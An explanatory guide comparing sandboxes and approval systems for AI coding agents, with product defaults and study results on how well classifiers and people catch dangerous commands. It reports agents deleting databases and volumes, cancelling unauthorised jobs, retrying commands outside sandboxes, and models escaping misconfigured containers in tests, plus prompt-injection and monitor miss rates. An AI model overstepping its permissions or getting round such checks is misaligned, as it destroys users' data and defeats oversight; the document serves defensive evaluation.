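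Anthropic rates the set-up effort as medium for a dev container, which a code editor manages, and medium to high for a custom container. Once its files are on the disk, a container usually starts in about a second. Inside it, the agent doesn't have the user's installed tools, and `localhost` means the container itself, so a project needs a different address to reach a database on the laptop. Using a graphics card takes extra set-up on Linux and is often impossible on a Mac. Bubblewrap may fail inside a container unless the user accepts a weaker version of it.

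gVisor adds a layer between the container and the host. It is a program that answers most of the container's system calls itself, so fewer reach the real kernel. The price is that some software needs calls gVisor doesn't support.

### Small virtual machines

A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM is a stripped-down version that starts quickly. If an agent runs `rm -rf ~` in a microVM, the microVM's kernel deletes files from a virtual disk. To reach the host's files, a hostile program would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine. AWS Lambda relies on this kind of boundary to run customers' code.

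A microVM starts in seconds, and its main drawback is memory use. Docker Sandboxes, a free microVM product, takes half the computer's memory by default. Vaughan cites a reviewer who found the slowdown could be "crippling" even for simple projects. Each sandbox has its own Docker service, so an agent can build and run containers inside it. Graphics cards are usually unavailable because a microVM simulates very little hardware.

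Prasakis asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes of any kind what had given them trouble. Eight mentioned ports, localhost or networking, another eight had to set everything up from scratch, and seven found it hard or slow to share files. The respondents came from Prasakis's own contacts, a startup community and university forums, so their answers are examples of what can go wrong and can't be used to estimate how common each problem is.

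Prasakis then tested five microVM products on Macs, including SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote. Three could open a port to the host only if the user had specified it before starting the sandbox. None notified the sandbox when a file changed on the host, so a development server inside the sandbox may not reload when the user edits code on the host.

### Rented cloud machines

An agent can also run on a rented computer. If it runs `rm -rf ~` there, it deletes that machine's home folder, including any work it hasn't uploaded, but it can't reach anything on the laptop. The provider usually separates its customers with virtual machines. Docker began renting out microVMs in September, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026).

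Anthropic's cloud sessions need no set-up beyond a Claude subscription and, for work on a GitHub repository, usually a connected GitHub account. A machine rented by the hour takes more effort to set up and costs money until someone switches it off, as the DN42 operator found. The agent can't use databases or devices at home, but a user who needs a graphics card can rent a machine that has one.

| | Rules on a process | Container | MicroVM | Rented machine |
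|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of `rm -rf ~` | Deletes the project's working files if they are in the home folder | Deletes the container's home folder | Deletes the microVM's home folder | Deletes the rented machine's home folder |
| What it shares with the laptop | Kernel, installed programs, most readable files | Mounted folders, and the kernel on Linux | Mounted folders | Nothing, unless the user connects it |
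| Set-up | Little or none | Medium to high | One installation, or high if built by hand | None to high |
| Start-up | Immediate | About a second | Seconds | Seconds to minutes |
| Running cost | Almost none | Low | Often several GB of memory | Subscription or hourly charge |
| Likely to break | Docker and Podman | Local services, graphics cards | Ports, file-change notices, graphics cards | Anything that relies on the home network |

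### Five products on six measures

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. It covers five products installed on one Linux server with default settings, and combines original tests with public records up to May 2026. It assumes one person running untrusted code on their own machine, which is close to a hobbyist's situation.

| Measure | arrakis | e2b | microsandbox | gVisor | daytona |
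|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | MicroVM | MicroVM | MicroVM | Substitute kernel | Container |
| Different system calls made to the host, light / heavy work | 5 / 8 | 13 / 13 | 22 / 25 | 33 / 41 | 57 / 62 |
| Details of the host visible inside, out of 28 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Extra protections on by default, out of 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Flaws published in two years (those that might allow escape) | 2 (1) | 2 (2) | 0 | 3 (0) | 4 (4) |
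| Time on the same engine version | Over 471 days | 399 days if self-hosted | One to three months | Always current | Current |
| Automated testing with malformed input, in public | Tests exist but don't run | None | None | Continuous | Limited |

The first two rows mostly favour microVMs. Fewer kinds of system call expose less of the host's kernel, and a program that can't identify the host has less information to help it find a weakness. Code inside the container could read the host's exact kernel version and even the serial numbers of its disks.

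A second test of exposure ranked the sandboxes differently. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 kernel features that past attacks had used. It reached five in gVisor, seven in e2b, 11 in microsandbox and daytona, and 12 in arrakis, which had made the fewest system calls in the first test. The counts aren't fully comparable, because many of these requests in a microVM go to the sandbox's own kernel. Reaching 11 features there is probably less dangerous to the host than reaching 11 in a container.

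The row on extra protections also needs careful reading, because gVisor depends on these protections for its isolation, while a microVM adds them to a boundary it already has. Daytona scores low largely because it runs containers in Docker's privileged mode, which switches off several normal protections. An ordinary Docker container would probably score higher.

The lack of published flaws in microsandbox's engine is also a poor reason to choose microsandbox. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found no public automated testing of the engine and no independent study of it, so there may be no published flaws only because few people have looked for them.

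The long delays at arrakis and e2b came from the products, since the makers of the underlying engines had usually released fixes on the day they announced a flaw. Arrakis had kept the same engine version for 471 days, but its users had been exposed to a known flaw for only part of that time. It had left two serious flaws unfixed, one with a fix available for about 90 days and the other for about a week.

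Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their six measures into one ranking. On resistance to escape, gVisor was the only product to pass without reservations, and daytona failed. They based these judgements on design and history and carried out no attacks. Vaughan points out in *AI Code Sandbox Security Showdown* that their study also leaves out Seatbelt, Landlock and similar rules. It therefore can't show how the sandboxes built into Codex and Claude Code compare.

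None of the deletions described earlier involved a program breaking out of a sandbox. For a command like `rm -rf ~`, whether the user keeps the sandbox switched on matters more than how many system calls it makes. The differences between sandboxes matter more when the agent runs code from strangers or works unattended for long periods. In tests, capable models have escaped from misconfigured or outdated containers, which is a reason to use a sandbox with a separate kernel and to install updates promptly.

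### When the sandbox contains the things at risk

A sandbox probably fails more often because of what its owner shares with it than because something breaks out. These two commands start the same container:

```
docker run -it -v "$HOME":/root agent-image
docker run -it -v "$HOME/projects/app":/work agent-image
```

The `-v` option mounts a folder from the host. The first command puts the user's real home folder where the container's own home folder would be, so `rm -rf ~` now deletes the photographs. A microVM with the same mount would be no safer, because a deletion in a shared folder also happens on the host. The second command exposes only one project. Mounting a folder read-only prevents deletion, but the agent can still read everything in it.

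Sharing the whole folder saves people from rebuilding their settings, tools and logins, a task that was one of the two most common complaints in Prasakis's survey. Copying in only the few settings the agent needs takes longer the first time but exposes much less. SideKernel copies Claude Code's add-ons automatically and asks the user to approve each extra file.

Keys cause a similar problem. If the file containing PocketOS's Railway token had been in a mounted folder, and the agent could reach Railway, even the strongest microVM wouldn't have prevented the deletion. The volume was on Railway's servers, so the agent could have deleted it without escaping the sandbox. Mounting only the project doesn't always keep keys out, because the project may contain some itself, as the repository in the July Codex case did.

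Some sandboxes keep the key outside and add it to requests as they leave. This stops the agent from copying the key, but the agent can still use the key for anything the service allows unless something also checks the requests. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the company's cloud service checks GitHub requests, for instance to confirm that the agent is changing only its assigned branch.

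The Docker control socket is easier to overlook. Docker creates containers through a background service, which normally runs with administrator rights and receives instructions from other programs through a file called a socket. Users sometimes mount this file in an agent's container so that the agent can create other containers. But the service carries out instructions from any program that can use the socket, including ones that affect the host's files, so the agent effectively becomes an administrator of the host. A microVM with its own Docker service avoids this, because the agent controls only the containers inside the microVM.

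Even when a project is mounted correctly, an agent can change files that the user's own computer may later run outside the sandbox. These include Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments. Anthropic's beta program blocks writing to Git hooks and several similar files by default. On Linux, this protection doesn't reliably cover repositories inside the project folder or any the agent creates during the session, so Anthropic advises users to review those files after an unattended run.

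## What do today's agent tools restrict by default?

On first launch, OpenAI's Codex confines the agent's commands to the project and blocks their internet access. Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Antigravity CLI start with their sandboxes off, so any command that passes the approval check runs with the user's full permissions. None of the three limits the length or cost of a single run by default.

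The table shows what each program restricts after someone installs it on a Mac or Linux machine, signs in with a personal account and changes no settings.

| | Codex | Claude Code on a Pro, Max or Team plan | Antigravity CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can it write? | The project and temporary folders | Anywhere the user can | The trusted folder, or anywhere the user can through an approved command |
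| What can it read? | Almost everything the user can | Everything the user can | The trusted folder, or everything the user can through an approved command |
| Can it reach the network? | Not from commands, and web search uses stored results | Yes | Yes, through approved commands |
| Who approves actions? | The user, when an action would cross the boundary | A classifier | The user, for each command |
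| Is there a spending or step limit? | Only the plan's quota | Only the plan's quota | None per run, but use of AI credits is off |
| Date or version | June to November 2026 | December 2026 | Version 1.1.27 |

### What Codex allows without asking

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends the settings in the table for folders under version control and read-only mode for all others. In read-only mode, the agent needs approval to edit a file or run a command. This distinction makes sense because Git can undo a bad edit, though only back to the last commit. Even in a writable project, `.git` and two folders for agent settings stay read-only.

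Inside the boundary, Codex works without stopping. Suppose an agent is fixing a failing test and wants to run four commands:

- `rm -rf build` deletes a folder of generated files inside the project. It runs without a prompt.
- `cat ~/.aws/credentials` prints the keys to the user's AWS account. It also runs without a prompt, because the default restricts writing far more than reading.
- `npm install` downloads packages, so Codex asks before letting it use the network.
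- `rm -rf ~/Documents` fails because the folder is outside the project. Codex can then ask the user to let it run outside the sandbox.

The second command can't send the keys anywhere itself because its network access is off, but its output becomes part of the prompt sent to OpenAI's servers, so the keys still leave the laptop.

A user can close this gap with permission profiles, which were in beta when OpenAI documented them in July. OpenAI's *Permissions* explains how to forbid reading particular files. A profile for a personal laptop might look like this:

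```
default_permissions = "careful"

[permissions.careful]
extends = ":workspace"

[permissions.careful.filesystem]
"~/.ssh" = "deny"
"~/.aws" = "deny"

[permissions.careful.filesystem.":workspace_roots"]
"**/*.env" = "deny"
```

The profile keeps the normal project boundary and blocks two common folders of keys, plus any `.env` files in the project. However, if `sandbox_mode` appears in any configuration file, or the user starts Codex with the `--sandbox` option, Codex normally ignores the profile and applies its older sandbox settings instead. A user could therefore cancel these rules by accident with an option copied from an old tutorial.

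Codex can still search the web when its network access is off. By default, it gets results from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the chance of a prompt injection from a live page. Full access removes the sandbox and also switches search to live pages.

Codex has a separate rule for tools from MCP servers: it always asks before calling one labelled destructive. This helps only if the tool's developer labelled it correctly.

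The ChatGPT desktop app, which also runs local tasks, makes it slightly harder to give up these restrictions. Its menu doesn't show Auto-review or Full access until the user enables them in the settings, according to *权限*, the Chinese edition of OpenAI's guide to permission modes. On the command line, the single option `--yolo` removes both the sandbox and the approvals.

Codex also has a cloud version, which runs in containers that OpenAI manages. The setup stage can use the internet to install packages, and then the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. Before the agent starts, OpenAI removes any secrets the user has configured.

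*Codex CLI review*, from the small review site Brethof AI, tested the program on Linux and found that commands run in a sandbox by default. It also criticised Codex for sending usage data to OpenAI without asking. The network restriction covers the agent's commands but not Codex itself.

### What Claude Code allows, with and without its sandbox

Claude Code's starting mode depends on how the user pays. Since 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had already chosen another mode. Auto mode was still optional then for people using Claude Code through the API or a cloud provider, but Anthropic planned to make it their default the following month. API customers may therefore want to check their mode, which they can change with Shift+Tab.

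In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions, including those inside the project. If it blocks three in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

The sandbox was still off by default in early December, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. The user can turn it on by typing `/sandbox`, and its limits are then similar to those in Codex. Commands can write to the project and a temporary folder, and they can read most of the machine, including the folders where SSH and AWS keep their keys. They also inherit any secrets stored in environment variables. Connections go through a proxy that checks each address against a list that starts empty.

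When Claude Code's sandbox is in auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without a prompt, even if the user has chosen to approve everything by hand. Claude Code would ask that user before editing a file with its own editing tool, but a sandboxed shell command could make the same change without asking.

Three other defaults make the sandbox weaker than it looks:

- If a required package is missing, or the computer can't run the sandbox, Claude Code runs the commands without it.
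- If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude can try it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or the classifier decides whether to allow this.
- In bypass mode, nobody decides. The retry runs without a prompt, and sandboxed commands can also reach any address the user hasn't specifically blocked.

With the default settings, an agent in bypass mode can leave the sandbox whenever a command fails. This matters for unattended work because someone might reasonably turn on the sandbox and then choose bypass mode, expecting the sandbox to contain whatever the agent does.

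Anthropic provides settings that prevent the first two problems. For one person, they go in `~/.claude/settings.json`:

```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "failIfUnavailable": true,
    "allowUnsandboxedCommands": false
  }
}
```

The second setting makes Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and the third stops the agent from retrying a command outside the sandbox. In bypass mode, restricting network access requires another setting, `strictAllowlist`, which blocks every address the user hasn't listed. On native Windows, where there is no sandbox, Claude Code won't start with these settings.

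The user can test the sandbox by asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which tries to create an empty file in the home folder. The command should fail unless the session started in the home folder. Typing it directly at Claude Code's `!` prompt is not a reliable test, because commands entered there usually run outside the sandbox.

The local sandbox in GitHub's Copilot app is also off by default, as GitHub (2026) announced in September, but it handles a failure to start more safely. Once a user turns it on, a command fails with an error if the operating system can't enforce the requested limits.

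### Why OpenAI confines first and Anthropic approves first

The two products still differ after a year of changes. For most individual users, Claude Code now uses a classifier instead of a person to decide whether a command may run, but that decision still comes before anything limits what the command can do. Codex has limited file and network access throughout. In November, *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) described the same kind of limits that OpenAI had documented in June.

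OpenAI sandboxes Codex because running commands on the user's computer is one of the things it does most often, and doing so carries risk. Bolin calls the sandbox one layer of a defence that begins with training the model. The sandbox also has to let Codex work with the tools and files already in the user's environment. This helps explain why the default leaves so much of the disk readable, since a compiler or test runner may need files from many places.

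Anthropic wants to stop harmful actions without interrupting the user. Its classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and lets the rest go ahead. Anthropic also wants Claude to work for hours on large tasks, which isn't practical if someone has to keep answering prompts.

Anthropic has promoted the sandbox as an improvement to both security and productivity but leaves it optional, probably in part because turning it on by default would break some people's projects. On Linux, it needs two extra packages, and recent versions of Ubuntu may also need a change to their security settings. Plain SSH and most database programs can't connect through the sandbox's proxy, even when the user has allowed the address.

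Anthropic's documentation also contains the best argument against relying on approval alone. A classifier evaluates a command's text before it runs, while the operating system restricts what the running program does. Anthropic points out that the sandbox boundary holds even if a command does more than its name suggests. The `prisma migrate diff` command that erased a hobbyist's database in July did more than its name suggests, but the database was on another company's servers, so a sandbox would have helped only by blocking the connection.

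Approval also has an advantage, because it can depend on what the user requested. Codex's default lets an agent delete all the project's source code without asking, whereas a classifier might detect that the user had asked for something quite different.

For a hobbyist who never changes the settings, Codex therefore protects better against accidental deletions outside the project. Claude Code may well protect better inside the project, depending on how good its classifier is. Users of either product can have both protections. Claude Code's sandbox works with auto mode, and Codex can send requests to act outside its sandbox to a second model instead of the user.

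### Google's Antigravity CLI and Grok Build

Antigravity CLI replaces Gemini CLI, Google's earlier command-line agent. When a user opens a new folder, Antigravity CLI displays a prompt to confirm that they trust the contents and a notice that it needs permission to read, edit and execute files there. If the user refuses, the program closes.

According to Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI*, the default approval setting is `request-review`, which makes the agent pause before any command, file change or call to an outside service that the user hasn't already approved. Access to files outside the working folder is off by default, but the sandbox is off too, so an approved command can reach well beyond that folder.

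A user who gets tired of the prompts can choose between two settings that run commands without asking. `proceed-in-sandbox` runs them inside an isolated container, while `always-proceed` runs them directly on the user's machine. The two are next to each other in the menu, but the first is much less risky.

The default may not always require approval for file changes. In the forum post *Antigravity CLI missing Gemini CLI features*, a user reported that the agent edited and wrote files without asking, even though the setting was `request-review`, and wondered whether this was intended. Trusting the folder may count as approving edits inside it, but according to Google's tutorial, users should expect permission requests when the agent creates files. Anyone relying on those prompts should test them on a folder they don't mind losing.

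Cursor, now called Grok Build, started confining its agents earlier. From version 2.0, in October 2025, it ran commands in a sandbox by default on Macs, with write access to the project and no internet access. The agent at PocketOS was running in Cursor when it sent its request to Railway six months later, so the network restriction did not stop it, for whatever reason.

### Always-on agents such as OpenClaw

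OpenClaw runs continuously and takes instructions through chat apps, so its owner may be away from the computer when it acts. In early 2026, it ran the owner's tools directly on the host by default, with the same access to files and the network as the owner's account. The owner had to change the configuration to run them in Docker containers instead.

This default is riskier in an always-on agent than in a coding agent. A programmer usually opens a coding agent in one project and watches at least some of its work. An always-on agent reads messages from other people and may have access to email, calendars and files all day. The weakness that Pirch and colleagues found in OpenClaw's own file checks makes a separate boundary more important.

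Two projects supply a sandbox. NemoClaw, which NVIDIA released in March 2026, runs OpenClaw in one built on Linux features such as Landlock and seccomp. The agent can write only to its own folder and a temporary folder. NemoClaw blocks connections to any address that isn't on its list of allowed addresses and lets the operator decide whether to permit them.

IronClaw, from NEAR AI, is a separate program inspired by OpenClaw. It runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly, a format for running code in a restricted environment. Each tool can use only the abilities and reach only the web addresses assigned to it. IronClaw keeps passwords and keys outside the tools and adds them to approved requests.

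These programs were changing quickly in the spring, so owners should check the settings in their installed version. An agent that runs continuously also needs a hard cap set at the provider, whatever its sandbox restricts.

OpenAI runs agents of this kind for its own staff by combining Codex's sandbox with automatic review, a separate identity for each agent, monitoring, and trusted services that control the agents from outside. An individual could manage the sandbox and a separate account for the agent, but probably not the rest.

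### Why libraries leave isolation to the developer

LangGraph, CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK have very different defaults because their users are writing an agent instead of installing one. The developer writes ordinary functions and tells the library which of them the model can call. A function might look like this:

```
def clean_exports(folder):
    delete_folder(folder)
```

The model chooses the value of `folder`. If it chooses the home folder, the library passes that value to the function, which deletes the folder. Unless the developer adds restrictions, the function runs without approval and can read, write and connect wherever the rest of the program can. The libraries limit steps or turns by default, but they don't limit spending.

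It's hard to build a safe boundary into a library because the right boundary depends on what each function does and where the program runs. `clean_exports` should touch only one folder, while another function needs the production database. The same program may run on a laptop today and next month in a company's container that already isolates it. Any strict rule would break many legitimate programs, and developers would have to turn it off before doing anything useful.

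The developer can often get more protection from the function than from a sandbox:

```
def clean_exports():
    delete_contents_of("/home/me/app/exports")
```

The model can now decide whether to clean the exports but can't choose what to delete. This works well for a small number of fixed jobs, but not for an agent that writes and runs its own code, because the developer can't predict what the code will do.

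OpenAI's Sandbox Agents, added to the Agents SDK in April 2026, are meant for that kind of agent. The developer describes a workspace, including the files the agent starts with, and chooses whether to create it on their own machine, in a Docker container or with a hosting company. The model then gets tools for running commands and editing files in that workspace.

The loop that calls the model stays outside the workspace, so the model's API key doesn't have to be inside it. The developer can also save the workspace and resume from it later, which is useful if a long run stops at a limit.

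Sandbox Agents are opt-in and don't change what an ordinary agent in the SDK can do. Any normal function the developer adds still runs in the main program, with all its permissions. The strength of the boundary also depends on where the workspace is. The Docker option runs it in a container, but the local option doesn't.

### Environments a hobbyist can add

People who don't like an agent's defaults can leave them alone and put the whole agent in a separate environment. Docker Sandboxes, the free microVM product described earlier, is one of the easier choices. Docker's *Codex*, a guide to using the product with OpenAI's agent, gives the command for one project:

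```
sbx run codex ~/my-project
```

Docker still marked this as Early Access in June. The user can give it an OpenAI API key or log in with a ChatGPT account. The login happens on the host, and the resulting tokens go into the operating system's keychain.

If the user doesn't name a folder, Docker shares the current one with the agent. A new terminal window usually opens in the home folder, so typing `sbx run codex` there would share all the user's personal files. Naming the project folder every time avoids this.

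OpenAI offers an example dev container with Codex, common programming tools and a firewall that allows only listed addresses. It needs Docker and either VS Code with the Dev Containers extension or a command-line tool. OpenAI warns that if the user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can still steal anything there, including the Codex login. It recommends turning the sandbox off only with trusted code.

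Another option is the beta program described earlier, which confines all of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, this includes the file tools, MCP servers and hooks that the built-in sandbox doesn't cover.

A newer approach keeps the agent on the host and sends only its commands to a sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) introduces three prototypes that work with Claude Code, Codex and a smaller agent called Pi. The simplest needs only Node.js 22.19 or later and takes two commands. The first starts the sandbox by downloading Alpine Linux and running it in an emulator (a program that imitates a computer's processor), and the second starts Pi.

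The sandbox can access only the folders the user shares, and it has no network access until the user turns on a proxy and lists the permitted addresses. The proxy can also add API keys to requests so that the commands never receive them. Emulation is usually slow, so this version probably suits small scripts better than large builds. The other two prototypes use Apple's containers and a conventional virtual machine.

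Willison kept the agent outside the sandbox partly to stop it from altering itself or its immediate environment, and partly because a boundary around the commands alone is easier to check. This works only if every tool goes through the sandbox, so the command for starting Pi includes an option that turns off the agent's built-in tools. A user who left out that option could give the agent another way to reach the host.

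| Environment | What runs inside | What it requires | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | The whole agent | Docker's `sbx` program | Takes half the computer's memory by default |
| OpenAI's dev container | The whole agent | Docker, plus VS Code or a command-line tool | The Codex login is inside the container |
| Anthropic's beta program | The whole agent | An extra package and a list of what the agent needs | Still in beta, and shares the host's kernel |
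| External sandbox (Willison) | The agent's commands | Node.js for the simplest version | A prototype, and probably slow |

These environments also make it practical to use cheaper models. The approval classifiers come with particular products, and someone running a small model at home may have nothing similar. Willison argues that such models make more mistakes and are easier to trick with prompt injection, so they have a greater need for a boundary that doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

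## Should a person, a rule or a classifier approve an agent's actions?

A classifier should approve most actions, fixed rules should decide the clear cases, and a person should approve the few irreversible actions. In an Anthropic study, people answering a stream of prompts refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of them. But the classifier does much worse when the user's request is ambiguous, and it can miss danger in a file that a command runs.

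### Prompts, rules and classifiers

A person answering an approval prompt may have information the software lacks, such as which database holds real customers' data. But people who see many prompts tend to stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts in March 2026 and 97% by August, according to Anthropic. These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe.

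A rule compares a tool call with a pattern written in advance. In Claude Code, an allow rule lets matching calls run, a deny rule blocks them, and an ask rule forces an approval prompt. Rules are fast and predictable, but they only match text. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for `git push` covers only commands that begin with those words, so a push written another way gets no prompt. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume with a web request, which a rule for Railway's command-line tool would not have matched.

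A classifier can distinguish "force-push this branch" from "clean up the repo", which is hard to do with a fixed pattern. But it can be wrong, and it may not give the same answer every time.

Claude Code combines all three. Deny rules apply in every mode, even bypass mode, and ask rules still prompt the user when a classifier handles everything else. Claude Code also has built-in rules, such as not automatically approving `rm -rf ~` in any mode, although users can turn off that prompt in bypass mode.

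### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

By November, auto mode was the starting mode for new terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Anthropic divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. **Safe tools and the user's rules.** Reading and searching files needs no further check, and neither does a command that matches a narrow allow rule such as `npm test`. Auto mode ignores broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let almost anything skip the classifier.
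2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent's editing tools can change project files without a check because the user can review the changes in version control. A few protected files are an exception.
3. **Everything else.** Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools go to the classifier.

The classifier first gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block the action if in doubt. Most actions pass this check and run immediately. If the classifier flags an action, it reads the same input again and reasons about it before making a final decision.

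The second stage prevents many unnecessary blocks but also lets more harmful actions through. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. With the second stage added, the share of overeager actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier reads the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't bias it toward approval. It also withholds tool outputs, where an attacker might have planted text. A separate scanner checks those outputs and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

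This makes the classifier harder to manipulate, but it also hides useful facts from it. If an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't see the list where the agent found it. Anthropic has filled some of these gaps. For example, Claude Code now runs `git status` before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and shows the classifier whether there is any.

The user's wording affects what a classifier allows. According to Anthropic, a specific request can override most of its classifier's blocks, but a general one can't. Sending private data outside is in a stricter category that no user request can override. The classifier also takes into account instructions such as "don't push", but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that an instruction can be lost if compaction removes the message containing it. A deny rule still applies after compaction.

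After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the prompts return. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and approving the prompted action resumes auto mode.

During an unattended run, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. By September, it only blocked the action and let the agent continue, so a scheduled job needs its own limit on time or steps.

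### How Codex's Auto-review differs

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that decides in place of the user whether an action may go outside the sandbox. It reviews only tool calls that would otherwise need the user's approval, such as a command that needs network access. It doesn't review commands that delete files inside the project, because the sandbox already allows them.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
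|---|---|---|
| What does it review? | Most shell commands and outside tools, even when the sandbox is off | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval |
| Does it read tool outputs? | No | Yes, where relevant |
| Can it look things up? | No, though Claude Code supplies some facts | Yes, with read-only checks, which it rarely uses |
| When does it stop trying? | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | After 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |
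| What happens then? | The user gets prompts again, if present | Codex ends the current turn |

OpenAI's reviewer reads tool outputs, which gives it more context but also exposes it to any text an attacker has planted in them. Anthropic's classifier did worse on the company's set of overeager actions when it could read tool outputs and the agent's messages. That result may not apply to OpenAI's reviewer, which uses a different model and different instructions.

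Most of the actions an agent takes in Codex stay inside the sandbox and don't need approval. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Instead, they went to an automatic reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

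The reviewer also refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. This figure isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's results, which came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands, and that it doesn't guarantee security.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in a test environment and answer its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about this prompt.

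Only 143 testers refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other two figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone. It would also have interrupted everyone throughout the session.

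Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed the same. Approval fatigue probably explains the drop, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who worked fastest and read least.

The testers were probably less careful because they weren't working on their own code. They had no customers or photographs to lose, and may have assumed that a test environment was disposable. They also knew less about the project than its owner would. But they were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, so some may have paid more attention than they would at home.

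The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a hobbyist would refuse to delete their own database. But to match the classifier, owners would have to catch about six and a half times as many commands as the testers did. Even if they caught three times as many, they would still approve 59%. The classifier probably does catch obvious dangers more often than owners would, even though the comparison comes from the company that makes the classifier.

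### What the classifier misses in real use

In the March tests, which used Anthropic's own traffic, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents. This is a tolerable nuisance, because a blocked agent can usually find another way to do its task.

Anthropic also tested the classifier on 52 real overeager actions, and it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to force-push, which can overwrite the history on the server.

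Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a big improvement on bypass mode but arguably worse for someone who carefully approves every action. The August study suggests that few people keep that up for long.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. In 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions, the agent took a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested. "Seriously harmful" meant a score of at least seven on a ten-point scale, where seven is comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

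The comparison includes only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, so these figures don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. A model then graded how much harm each session had caused and how clearly the user had asked for it.

The comparison could also mislead if the safety system flagged the two modes at different rates. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, about six in 10,000 manual sessions and seven in 10,000 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm, which reverses the result. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. This comparison is weaker evidence than the study with paid testers.

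### Why an independent test found that it missed 81%

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. The agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Each task had a fixed list of what the user had authorised, and also included similar items that the agent was supposed to leave alone. A typical request was "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", when someone else also had a job for that ticket.

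The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142.

| | Unauthorised actions allowed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| Edits to project files, which it doesn't check | 51 of 51 | 0 of 42 |
| All actions | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

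Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the test environment, which stored its records of jobs and files inside the project. Auto mode treated changes to these records as ordinary edits and let them through. This matters more for someone who keeps live data or server settings in a project folder than for someone who keeps only code there.

Of the 115 unauthorised actions that auto mode missed, 78 came from one kind of task, removing stored files. In the other three kinds, it missed 37 of 58 (64%).

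The rest of the gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, and the classifier couldn't read the command output that might have shown who owned them. Anthropic's 52 cases were all actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later. If an agent cancelled a colleague's job and nobody noticed, the set would not include it. The miss rate in everyday use could therefore be higher than 17%, but it is almost certainly lower than 81% for work that isn't designed to be ambiguous.

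Auto mode helped only slightly in this test. The agent completed 42 of the 128 tasks safely, compared with 38 in bypass mode. Claude Opus decided which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its decisions agreed with 44.

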